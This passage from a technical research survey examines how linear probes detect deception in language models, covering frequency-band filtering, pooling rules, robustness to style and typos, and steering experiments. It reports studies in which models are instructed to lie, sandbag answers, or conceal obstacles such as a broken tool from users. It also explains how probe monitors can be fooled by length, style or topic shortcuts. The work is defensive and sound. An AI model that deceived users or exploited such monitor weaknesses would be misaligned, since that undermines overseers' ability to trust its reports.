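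Tamkin and colleagues retrained BERT with each fifth of its coordinates restricted to a different frequency band. A classifier that used only the slowest fifth got 45.1% of topics right. One that used only the fastest fifth got 5.3%, close to the 5% expected from guessing among 20 topics. For parts of speech, which change from word to word, accuracy was 16.8% with the slowest fifth and 84.1% with the fastest.

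A linear token classifier can generally use a frequency band only if the token labels vary at those frequencies. Most deception datasets give each reply a single label, so a linear probe trained on them token by token would fail on every band that excludes the constant component. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that deception leaves only slowly changing traces.

### Learning which time scales matter

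A researcher can train a filter to select frequencies instead of choosing the bands by hand. *Spectral Probing* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) gives each frequency a weight between 0 and 1 and trains the weights together with the classifier. It stretches or shrinks the filter to fit each text, so each weight applies to roughly the same period in tokens.

On BERT, the learned filter reached 95.9% for parts of speech, only 0.1 points above no filter but 5.2 points above the best fixed band. For topics it reached 72.1%, against 71.2% with the fixed low band and 41.3% with no filter. The parts-of-speech filter gave more weight to fast waves but also kept a surprising amount of the slower ones, presumably because some words' part of speech depends on context.

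Müller-Eberstein and colleagues then trained filters for seven tasks in six languages, and none of the filters fully excluded the low frequencies. The filters for a given task were very similar across languages, with an overlap of 94% to 98%. But the filters for topic and sentiment were also almost the same. A classifier that relies on low frequencies could therefore be using either property, and there is no reason to think that deception would occupy a frequency band that no other property shares.

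Other researchers use time scales to find features without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) trained one with 16,000 features and added a penalty that pushes a fifth of them to activate similarly at neighboring tokens and differently in unrelated texts. These smooth features mostly captured what a passage was about and which text it came from, while the others captured grammar.

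The time scale affected what the smooth features captured. Comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbor raised the features' accuracy at identifying the source text by 0.11 and lowered their accuracy at identifying parts of speech by 0.10.

Smooth features can still be shortcuts. Bhalla and colleagues applied their smooth features to pairs of replies in which people had chosen the less harmful one. Some of the features that separated chosen from rejected replies were about crime or violence, which are relevant to harm. Others were about legal language, quotations and transition phrases. These appeared because the rejected replies tended to be longer and to go along with the request, while many of the chosen ones were a single irrelevant sentence. A safety classifier trained on this data could learn to detect length from features that look smooth and meaningful.

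Fixed cosine waves also fit a language model's activations only roughly. A cosine wave has the same strength from the first token to the last, but *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) found that the relation between nearby activations changes with their position in the text. It also found that the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of an activation. The paper therefore splits each activation into a part that is predictable from earlier activations and a part that is new. A test of deception probes could use this split instead of cosine bands. A monitor could then apply it while the model is still writing, which isn't possible with a cosine filter because the filter uses every token in the reply.

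### A hallucination detector that uses frequencies across layers

The best-known use of Fourier analysis for a related problem transforms the activations across layers, not tokens. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucination Detection*, call their method HSAD and compare it to a human lie detector. It works as follows:

1. At one token, usually the last of the answer, take four vectors from every layer: the output of each of the layer's two parts, and the running total after each of them.
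2. Line these up in order, which gives each coordinate a sequence of 128 values in a 32-layer model.
3. Apply a Fourier transform to each sequence, discard the constant term, and keep the strength of the strongest remaining wave.
4. Train a small neural network on these strengths, one per coordinate, to predict whether the answer is a hallucination.

HSAD had the highest AUROC on all four sets of questions with both models:

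| Questions | HSAD, Qwen-2.5-7B | Best other method | HSAD, Llama-3.1-8B | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.815 | 0.714 |
| TriviaQA | 0.921 | 0.734 | 0.867 | 0.802 |
| SciQ | 0.947 | 0.766 | 0.855 | 0.771 |
| NQ Open | 0.883 | 0.657 | 0.807 | 0.627 |

Most of the other methods don't train on labelled hallucinations, and the comparison doesn't include an ordinary supervised probe. Some of HSAD's lead may therefore come from training on labels.

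To test whether the Fourier transform helped, Li and colleagues replaced it with the highest value in each sequence. This version did significantly worse, but the comparison is weak because the highest value discards nearly everything about how the sequence varies. A better test would keep the transform and shuffle the layers. This would change the frequencies but not the values, so a drop in performance would show that the order of the layers matters.

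It is also doubtful that HSAD really discards the average level. Its four vectors alternate between a running total and the much smaller amount that one part of the layer adds to it. If the totals were all 10 and the additions were close to 0, the sequence would be

10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, …

This sequence is a constant 5 plus an alternation between +5 and −5. HSAD discards the constant, and the strongest wave left is the alternation, which is exactly as large. In a real model, the totals change from layer to layer and the additions are not zero, so the two would not match exactly. Still, a method that appears to measure rapid change across layers could partly be measuring how large the activations are.

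Even if the frequencies matter, HSAD's success doesn't show what property it detects. Li and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if its automatic score for similarity to a reference answer is too low. That includes honest mistakes, and probably also some correct answers with unusual wording. The detector could be responding to falsehood, the model's uncertainty, the difficulty of the question or the form of the answer.

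Evidence from other hallucination detectors makes it quite plausible that the probe is detecting uncertainty and difficulty. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes on several larger models worked best before the model had started writing its answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC was 0.630 at that point and 0.601 four tokens later. A probe can't be detecting a false statement that the model hasn't made yet. Simple measures of the model's confidence in its output were also more accurate than the probes.

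A detector of uncertainty would be a poor detector of lies, because a model can deliberately give a wrong date without being uncertain about either the right date or its answer. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), some instructions to say false things raised next-token uncertainty in some models and lowered it in others. HSAD is a reason to try frequency features on deception data, but it is not evidence that they would work there.

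### An experiment that changed the pooling rule

The closest experiment on a deception probe, run in September 2026, compared two pooling rules. It followed up the August replication, in which probes trained on role-play ranked sandbagged answers as more honest than honest ones. The role-play data is free dialogue, while the sandbagging replies follow a rigid multiple-choice format. The experimenter tested whether averaging over the whole reply had made the probes sensitive to this difference.

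The test used 912 sandbagging replies in two versions. One was the original, with its reasoning and formatting tags. The other was a fixed template, a single short sentence that gives the selected answer. The experimenter trained one probe on averages over whole role-play replies and another on averages over their last four tokens, then applied each to both versions. The model was Llama-3.2-3B, which had played no part in designing the test. These are the AUROCs:

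| Tokens averaged | Original reply | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit helped one probe and hurt the other. The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The experimenter had chosen this comparison in advance. Correcting an error in how the code split the training replies only reduced the difference to 0.395. So on this data, the pooling rule has a large effect on how a probe responds to format.

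The reason for the reversal is much less clear. The template removes the formatting and also the model's reasoning, which had shown that an answer was sandbagged, so a short template reply labeled "deceptive" may contain no sign of deception. The template also always puts the answer near the end, where the last-four-token probe reads it. In earlier trials, removing only the formatting tags did not meaningfully improve the whole-reply scores, so the tags alone probably don't explain the reversal. In the same trials, the template had almost no effect on the whole-reply score for Gemma-2-9B, so the result may not extend beyond Llama models.

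The source of the questions is another confound. Nearly all the sandbagged answers came from a test of hazardous knowledge, and nearly all the honest ones came from a general-knowledge test. A score based only on which test a question came from had an AUC of 0.946. A probe that responded to hazardous topics could therefore do very well on this data, or very badly if it scored those topics as honest. The opposite changes also appeared within each set of questions, which counts against this explanation, but one set had only 21 deceptive replies and the other only 29 honest ones.

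The interval also understates the uncertainty, because it treats both probes as fixed. Training them again on different role-play examples could give different results.

The experiment isn't a test of frequency either. Pooling over four tokens still takes an average, and changing the pooling rule changed the window's position, its length and the probe's weights all at once.

Other results confirm that pooling can matter a lot. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared ways of reading truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and reading the last token worked better than maximum pooling in all six cases. Apollo Research lists a known failure of its deception probe, where the mean score can be wrong even when the individual token scores are reasonable.

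### A protocol for deception probes

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have band-filtered a deception probe, so the test below is only a proposal. The nearest work is *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), which averages an AI agent's activations over its first step, then its first two steps, and so on. It applies the same fixed detectors to each average. This measures how evidence of a coming deception builds up, but every score comes from an average. The most complex probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained combines information across both tokens and layers. It could use a rhythm in the activations, but its success doesn't show whether it does.

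A band-filter test could go as follows:

1. **Equalize the length.** Take a stretch of the same length from the same place in every reply, such as the first 64 tokens.
2. **Define the bands by their periods in tokens.** For 64 tokens, one choice is the constant part (index 0), a slow band with periods of 32 to 128 tokens (indices 1–4), a middle band of 8 to 26 tokens (5–16) and a fast band of 2 to 8 tokens (17–63).
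3. **Test the frozen probe.** Remove one band at a time from its token scores and apply its usual pooling rule.
4. **Refit a probe on each band.** Use a measure of the band that does not average to zero.
5. **Remove random sets of frequencies** that match each band in number and in variance.
6. **Shuffle the activations** within each reply and repeat the refitting.
7. **Run the same analysis on the text alone**, using measurements such as word length and punctuation.

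Length comes first because it could easily produce a false result. In *Confidently Deceptive*, one model's replies were three to five times as long as those of the others. If lies are longer than honest replies, they contain slower waves that the honest replies are too short to have, and a classifier could use those waves to tell the two apart. Taking the stretch from the same place in each reply also helps, because activations behave differently early and late in a text. The researcher has to leave out replies that are too short, and should check that this doesn't remove many more lies than honest replies.

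The frozen test is informative for a probe with maximum pooling. The steady and one-spike replies from the earlier comparison of pooling rules both have a mean of 0.5. Removing the constant part lowers the maximum from 0.5 to 0 in the steady reply, but only from 4 to 3.5 in the one-spike reply. If AUROC hardly changes without the constant part, the probe must be relying on brief peaks.

For the refitted probes, the researcher can square the filtered values of each coordinate and average the squares, so that positive and negative values don't cancel. For example, the values 2, −2, −2, 2 have a mean of zero but a mean square of 4. This gives one number per coordinate for each band, which can be used as input to logistic regression. For the constant part, the researcher can use the plain average. If the dataset marks which words are false, the labels vary within a reply, so the researcher can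 also train directly on the filtered activations.

The random sets measure general damage, as deleting random words does in a test of cue words. They need to match the tested band in variance as well as in number of frequencies, because slow waves usually contain more of the variance. If one band contains most of the variance, no other set will match it, and the comparison for that band will be weak.

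Shuffling the activations keeps every value, and therefore the mean and the maximum, but destroys their order. If a probe refitted on the fast band does equally well after shuffling, it was relying on how much the activations vary rather than how fast.

An, Song and colleagues (2025) used controls similar to the last two in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*. They gave language models long runs of four-word sentences, each made of two two-word phrases, and looked for units whose activity repeated every two or four words. Earlier research had shown that a regular pattern of word types can produce such repetition even without a representation of grammar. An and colleagues therefore added a control with the words in random order, and compared each unit's activity with 1,000 random rearrangements of it. They also averaged activity over the tokens in each word, so that the way a model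 splits words couldn't create a rhythm. A deception dataset could also have a superficial rhythm if, for example, the lies more often contain bulleted lists with items of similar length.

This table gives the main possible results:

| Result | What it would suggest | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Only the constant part separates lies from honest replies | The evidence lasts through the reply | Whether it is an intention to mislead, or a style, topic or instruction |
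| The middle band also works | Something changes from phrase to phrase or sentence to sentence | Whether it is the truth of the claims or the layout |
| The fast band also works | Individual words matter | Whether they are false words or giveaway words |
| A refitted probe works on a band, but the frozen probe doesn't need it | The original probe ignores some of the available evidence | Whether that evidence would hold up on new data |
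| Removing a band does no more harm than removing a random set | The drop comes from general damage | Which time scale the probe uses, if any |
| A band works on replies of natural length but not on equal stretches | The classifier was probably using length | Whether a better signal exists |

### Why no band is superficial in itself

Each frequency band could contain both real evidence of deception and surface cues. A slow signal could come from an intention to mislead that the model represents the whole time it is writing, or from a formal tone. A signal that rises and falls over a sentence or so could come from a single lie in an otherwise accurate paragraph, or from a change of layout. A fast signal could come from a false number or from the word "definitely".

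A slow signal can still be a shortcut, as the smooth features that picked up on length show. There is some basis for associating slow signals with meaning and fast ones with surface detail. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that meaning accounts for more of a sentence's representation when one averages over its tokens, and grammar for more when one keeps the tokens separate. But a shortcut doesn't have to be grammatical, so this finding doesn't rule out slow shortcuts such as length.

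Fast signals can also be what a researcher wants. An April 2025 research note, *try training token level probes*, trained a probe on about 100 answers in which a language model had marked the exact words that made a statement false. In "the capital of France is London", only "London" would be marked. On new examples, the probe mostly gave high scores to the false word and low scores to everything else. It also detected whether a whole statement was false better than a probe trained on averages, despite having far fewer training examples.

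This was a truth probe on a very small model, and it did not work reliably on statements in a different format. But its signal clearly lasted for only a word or two, so a researcher who assumed that fast signals were artifacts and filtered them out would have removed most of the useful signal.

Results for a very different kind of frequency are a reason for similar caution. *Catching Contamination Before Generation* (Noël, 2025) treats the tokens as a network, with stronger links between tokens that have more attention between them. A signal has a high frequency if it differs a lot between strongly linked tokens. In a small model, high frequencies made up about 52% of the signal's energy for statements that agreed with the preceding context and about 5% for statements that contradicted it. This difference separated the two groups perfectly, but without the context the AUC was 0.497, about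 chance.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because the test had only 118 statements in a fixed template and Noël elsewhere reports an average difference of 0.035 for the same model. If the effect is real, the high frequencies in that experiment depended on whether a statement fitted its context, which is hardly superficial.

A frequency-band result is easier to interpret if the words are the same in both classes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a probe's token scores on two copies of the same reply, one following a system prompt with a deceptive persona and the other following a prompt with an honest persona. Subtracting one sequence of scores from the other removes whatever the wording contributes equally to both, and a researcher could then filter the difference into frequency bands. Length, layout and word choice can't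 explain the difference because the texts are identical. The persona still could, so the researcher would also need replies where the model lies without being told to.

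## Altering the text or the activations and watching the score

To test whether a probe uses surface cues, a researcher can change something that shouldn't matter, such as the writing style of a reply, and check whether the score changes. This is more direct than filtering by frequency, which can't show by itself whether the probe uses such cues. The researcher can delete cue words, rewrite the whole text while keeping its claims, or keep the text and edit the activations.

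### Changing the writing style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 on ordinary text but collapsed on text in eight other styles. Papernotes' unofficial summary of the paper lists these as pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic.

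A style that raised every score by the same amount would not change the AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. The styles must have shifted some replies more than others or shrunk the difference between lies and honest replies. For example, suppose honest replies score 0 on average and deceptive ones 1, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25. The AUROC is 0.998. If some replies are much more pirate-like than others, and this raises the standard deviation to 1, the AUROC falls to 0.76 even though the averages stay the same.

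Kumar then trained new probes on ordinary text plus some of the styles and tested them on the remaining styles. For the models with 4 and 27 billion parameters, the mean AUROC on unseen styles was 0.979 to 0.983. Augmentation worked well here, though it had mixed effects on shortcuts in image classifiers.

The ridge formula v = c/(s + λ) suggests why. Suppose that along one direction, ordinary replies have variance s = 1 and their covariance with the label is c = 0.5. With λ = 1, the direction's weight is 0.25. If the direction also responds strongly to style, adding the new styles to the training data might raise the variance to 100 without changing the covariance. The weight would then drop to 0.5/101, or about 0.005. A style change that moves the activation by 10 would shift the first probe's score by 2.5 and the second's by 0.05. The second probe therefore has to use directions that are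 less sensitive to style.

Such directions seem to exist. In Kumar's experiments, probes that used one dimension of the activations reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, but probes that used at least five recovered the signal. This also fits Yoo and Skapars' finding that the directions a probe weights most heavily appear to encode surface features of its training data, while other directions transfer better.

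The repaired probes could still be using a shortcut unrelated to style. According to Papernotes, the honest and deceptive examples come from different system prompts, as in most training sets for deception probes. The instruction to deceive appears in every style, so a probe that detects only the instruction could also do well on unseen styles. Kumar's result is good evidence that training on varied styles makes a probe less sensitive to style, but much weaker evidence that the probe detects deception.

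A competition in July 2026 varied style in a less controlled way. Its organisers fine-tuned models to tell lies of different lengths and styles, including comic ones such as the claim that Somalia is a delicious type of pasta. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, later ran five fixed linear probes on a wider collection of 28 datasets. Each probe significantly reversed its ranking on at least one dataset. These datasets also differ in topic and kind of lie, so we can't attribute the reversals to style alone.

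### Is the probe detecting uncertainty?

A probe might also be using entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, while two equally likely tokens give 0.69. If lying made a model less certain about how to continue, a probe could get a high AUROC by detecting uncertainty.

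The strongest correlation Kumar found between entropy and the scores was 0.454 in absolute value, so entropy would account for at most about a fifth of the variance in the scores. Kumar then removed the part of the signal that entropy could predict, and AUROC changed by no more than 0.004.

This is convincing evidence that the probes don't mainly detect entropy, but they may still use it a little. When AUROC is close to 1, removing a minor cue hardly lowers it. Suppose a probe combines several independent, normally distributed cues and has an AUROC of 0.998. If one cue contributes a fifth of the squared separation between the classes, removing it lowers the AUROC only to 0.995. The same test would be more sensitive on the unfamiliar styles, where the original probes scored much lower.

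### Typos, reordered clauses and translation

Truth probes don't recover as easily. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements in five ways. These are the effects on a non-linear probe of Llama-3.1-8B, for a dataset of simple statements called True-False:

| Alteration | Method | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | One to five random character changes | Fell as the text became less familiar |
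| Stray punctuation | An extra symbol every 5 to 25 characters | Fell as the text became less familiar |
| Reordered clauses | Word order like "Much to learn, you still have" | Fell as the text became less familiar |
| Negation | A negated statement with the opposite label | Almost none |
| Translation | Machine translation into French or Spanish | Fell more than familiarity would predict |

The researchers measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the tokens of a text. For N tokens with probabilities pᵢ, each given the tokens before it,

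perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

If a statement's four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, its perplexity is 2.8. A typo that lowers the last probability to 0.01 raises the perplexity to 6.3. Haller and colleagues checked that perplexity reflects what a model was trained on by using OLMo, a model family with public training data. Altered versions whose phrases were more common in that data tended to have lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69.

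They compared a linear probe and a small neural network, both trained on the activation at the statement's last token, with a method called P(True), which asks the model whether the statement is correct. All three had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements. The researchers then fitted a line to AUROC against perplexity. A more negative slope means a faster decline:

| Method, Llama-3.1-8B | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
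|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Non-linear probe | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| P(True) | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |

The paper calls these slopes standardised, but a slope between two standardised variables can't be below −1, so they must be on a different scale. They can still be used to compare datasets. The decline was steepest on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, for all three methods.

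Haller and colleagues trained and tested the probes on the altered text. Unlike a frozen probe, each new probe could learn whatever form the information took in that text, but it still did worse. The loss is therefore at least partly in the language model's representation of the statements, and better probe weights alone would not fully recover the lost performance.

The researchers chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. A model may need more layers to make sense of a misspelled statement, so a later layer might still separate true from false. But P(True) doesn't depend on a choice of layer, and its AUROC also fell, which suggests that the model itself had more trouble judging the altered statements.

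The decline was about as steep on exam questions the model had answered correctly. Haller and colleagues take this as a sign that a right answer doesn't imply a robust representation. But the model had answered the unaltered questions, and it may no longer have been able to answer them correctly once typos were added.

### Why one kind of probe recovers and the other does not

At first sight the two studies conflict, since training on altered text nearly restored Kumar's probes but did not restore those of Haller and colleagues. They differ in several ways:

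| | Kumar | Haller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Deception under instruction | Truth of a statement |
| Alteration | Writing style | Typos, punctuation, clause order, negation, translation |
| Training text | Ordinary text and some styles | Altered text |
| Test text | Styles left out of training | Text altered in the same way |
| Models | Gemma 3 | Ten Llama, OLMo and Gemma models |

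The difference in targets is probably the most important. A model told to deceive has that instruction in its context whatever style it writes in, and every later activation can contain a trace of it. To recognise that "The capital of France is Paris" is true, the model has to identify France and Paris from the statement itself. Changing the style usually leaves those names intact, but if a typo turns "Paris" into "Pqris", the model may not retrieve the fact, leaving nothing for a probe to find.

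The results also depend on the model. On True-False, the non-linear probe's slope was −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B, but −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B and −0.17 for Gemma-3-12B. Haller and colleagues therefore found little decline in Gemma, the only model family that both studies used.

However, a flat slope can also mean that a probe never worked well. Haller and colleagues left Llama-3.2-1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC started at 0.59 and had little room to fall. For Gemma-3-4B, the linear probe's slope and standard error both round to 0.00 on all four datasets. That looks more like a probe near chance than one that typos don't affect.

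I would not expect either result to overturn the other, but an experiment could check.

One could apply typos and new styles to instructed lies and plain statements in the same model, then test a frozen and a refitted probe on each. If the explanation above is right, typos should harm the truth probes much more than the deception probes.

The result on truth probes still matters for detecting deception, because deception research often relies on truth probes to identify a model's outputs as false, as Berger (2026) notes in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. Random typos are rare in a model's own replies, so the typo result mainly concerns text from users and other sources. The translation result is more worrying, because people use the same model in many languages.

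### Checking that the alteration preserved the label

An alteration can lower a probe's score by making the labels wrong. Suppose typos or mistranslations reverse the truth of 10% of the statements in each class, and the probe still perfectly separates true statements from false ones in the altered text. If the researcher keeps the old labels, the measured AUROC will be 0.90 instead of 1.0.

Changing the style of a reply can change its label too. A sarcastic model might answer "Oh sure, London is the capital of France" without meaning to mislead anyone. Flagging this reply is a mistake for a deception probe but not for a truth probe. A pirate voice raises a milder version of the problem, since the model may then treat the conversation as role-play.

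Several checks can catch these problems:

- **Compare the claims.** Someone who doesn't know the labels can judge whether both versions of a text make the same claims. A program can check that names, numbers and negations have survived.
- **Test the model's knowledge again.** The researcher can put the altered question to the model in a neutral conversation. If it no longer knows the answer, a wrong reply to that question isn't a lie.
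- **Check the behaviour again.** If the model writes a new reply in the new style, it may no longer follow the instruction to lie. Inserting a rewritten version of the old reply avoids this, but the model then hasn't written the text itself.
- **Include a plain rewrite.** The same tool should rewrite honest and deceptive replies, once in the new style and once in ordinary prose. If the plain version lowers AUROC just as much, the new style isn't to blame.

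Using identical replies removes the need for most of these checks, but the questions can still reveal the label, as they did in Al Zami and colleagues' experiment with identical denials. EleutherAI paired 120 trivia questions with the same reply, in which Gemma 3 27B denies knowing the answer. Gemma had answered half of the questions correctly in all five earlier attempts and the other half wrongly in all five. Three other language models, given only the text, separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They could apparently do this by using their own knowledge to predict which questions Gemma could answer. One model's own ability to answer a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82.

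### Rerunning the model without changing the prompt

Some scores change even when the researcher alters nothing. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. The order can depend on the batch size, the number of texts processed at once. The number format determines how coarsely the computer rounds.

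Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much this matters for 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes detect sentiment and spam, not deception. When they read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed between runs with different settings. When they read tokens that the model had generated, many more changed:

| Token that the probe reads | Verdicts that changed, all texts | Same generated tokens in both runs | Different generated tokens |
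|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The rounding itself hardly affected the probes, but it sometimes changed which word the model chose when two were almost equally likely, and the replies diverged from there. In a common low-precision format, changing only the batch size gave a different 20th token for 25% of the texts. With the most precise format, no verdict changed in 201,960 comparisons.

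Most of these changes did not show up in average performance. At the 20th token, accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as the other. AUROC moved by at most 0.0005. Researchers testing whether an alteration affects a probe should therefore compare the scores of individual replies as well as the averages.

These results also give a baseline for other tests. If adding a comma to a prompt changes 3% of verdicts on newly generated replies, rerunning the original prompt might change just as many. Using the same reply both times removes most of this variation. The baseline for a deception probe could be higher, since Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive when they have strict thresholds and harder examples.

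### Adding or removing a direction

In an intervention on activations, the researcher edits the activations while the model is running and watches the model's behavior instead of the probe's score. The score would be uninformative because adding α times a direction d to an activation changes a linear probe's score by exactly α(w · d), where w is the probe's weight vector, whatever d represents.

The two basic operations are

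adding: h′ = h + αd

removing: h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d)d

Here d has a length of 1, α sets the strength, and μ is an average activation. If h = (3, 1), μ = (0.5, 0) and d = (1, 0), removing d gives (0.5, 1). The first coordinate returns to its average and the second stays the same. Adding a direction, called steering, tests whether moving the activations that way can change behaviour. Removing it tests whether the model depends on that part of the activation.

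As with deleted cue words, the experiment needs a control for general damage. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that determines which language a model writes in, compares each intervention with random directions of the same length. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses such a control in an experiment on correct answers. It fitted a direction on 200 questions and steered Qwen2-7B on 617 others. Moving from the strongest negative to the strongest positive setting raised the measured outcome by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed it by −0.8 points, and a direction at right angles to the fitted one changed it by −0.3 points.

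Luikham tried to reduce deception in Llama-3.1-70B by subtracting several "deception" directions. The prompts gave the model a reason to deceive but didn't tell it to. Another model then scored the replies for fabrication, with these averages:

| Source of the direction | Strength −0.5 | Strength −1 | Strength −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Instructed deception, last prompt token | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
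| Instructed deception, reply | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| Uninstructed deception, last prompt token | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Uninstructed deception, reply | 2.3 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| Six random directions | 4.5–7.0 | 4.1–10.5 | 3.1–11.8 |

At the lowest strength, all four directions reduced fabrication more than any of the random ones. At the highest, none did, and one raised it to almost six times the original level. An experiment at a single strength could therefore have supported opposite conclusions, depending on the strength chosen. The last of the four directions also raised omissions, from 49.7 to 75.4 at the highest strength, but the replies were much less coherent at that strength.

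Steering has also reduced deception in AI agents. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* gave agents tasks with obstacles, such as a broken tool or a missing file, that they could report or conceal. A detector flagged 264 of 500 test runs as likely to end in deception, and the researchers steered those runs towards honesty. Honest outcomes rose from 50.0% to 71.6% of all 500 runs. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest, but 13 of the 48 that would have been honest became deceptive.

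The paper reports no comparison with random directions, and some of the gain could come simply from disturbing the runs. Most flagged runs were deceptive to begin with, so even a disturbance that flipped 27% of runs in each direction would have raised the honest share to about 59%. The observed gain is well above that, which is encouraging. But the researchers chose the steering strength that gave the most honest outcomes on the test runs, so 71.6% may be slightly too high.

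In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) switched off attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they switched off the 12 most influential of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and told the model to lie, it gave false answers only about as often as it normally makes mistakes.

This may show how the model receives the instruction to lie more than how it represents honesty. Huan and colleagues found that the tokens just before the reply draw information from words such as "lie" in the prompt, and that blocking this flow disrupts lying. A model that doesn't receive the instruction will simply answer the question.

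### Why steering can't identify what a probe detects

Steering along a probe's direction may make a model more honest even if the probe also responds to style. Suppose the direction combines honesty with formality. Pushing the activations along it could make the model both more honest and more formal, and the probe would still give false alarms on informal text. A researcher who measured only honesty would miss the probe's dependence on formality.

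The side effects of steering also don't show which features a probe relies on. Suppose one coordinate of the activation contains honesty plus politeness and another contains only politeness. A probe with weights of 1 and −1 subtracts the second from the first, so it responds only to honesty. But steering along the probe's weights, by adding (1, −1) to the activation, raises honesty by 2 and lowers politeness by 1, even though the probe ignores politeness.

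A direction can also detect deception well without having any effect on behaviour. In *Rift*, a direction separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but adding it to a small model did not produce coherent lies. Subtracting it from deceptive runs restored the truth in none of eight cases. That is a very small sample, and a method that worked 30% of the time would fail in all eight cases about 6% of the time.

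Jayabahu found something similar with a direction that identified the secret bit perfectly. Steering the model along this direction by up to 8.6% of the typical size of an activation had no consistent effect on how often it told rivals the truth. The unsteered model never told rivals the truth, so the experiment could detect only an increase. A small push towards honesty might have affected the model without changing any answers.

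Whether a direction controls behaviour also depends on what the model has to produce. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found a direction that controlled whether a model refused to answer, but no comparable direction for answering correctly. The paper points out that a model can always begin a refusal, whereas a correct answer requires a particular fact. In the same study, a probe refitted on a different version of the activations detected refusal as accurately as the original but had half the effect on behaviour.

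Removing a direction from the activations can fail because the direction also includes unrelated variation. In one experiment on refusal in Gemma-2, removing the difference between the two classes' average activations raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points instead of lowering it. The experimenter then refitted the direction after taking out the largest source of variation within each class, which might be formality or length, for example. Removing the new direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 percentage points. Even if a direction has no unrelated variation, later layers may rebuild the removed information from other parts of the activation.

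Steering a surface cue would be a more informative way to test whether a deception probe uses it. A researcher could find a direction for formality, add it at an early layer while the model reads a fixed set of honest replies, and apply the deception probe at a later layer. The layers in between would process the change, so the change in score wouldn't follow from simple arithmetic. If the scores rose much more than they did with random directions of the same length, the probe would be responding to formality or to something the model computes from it.
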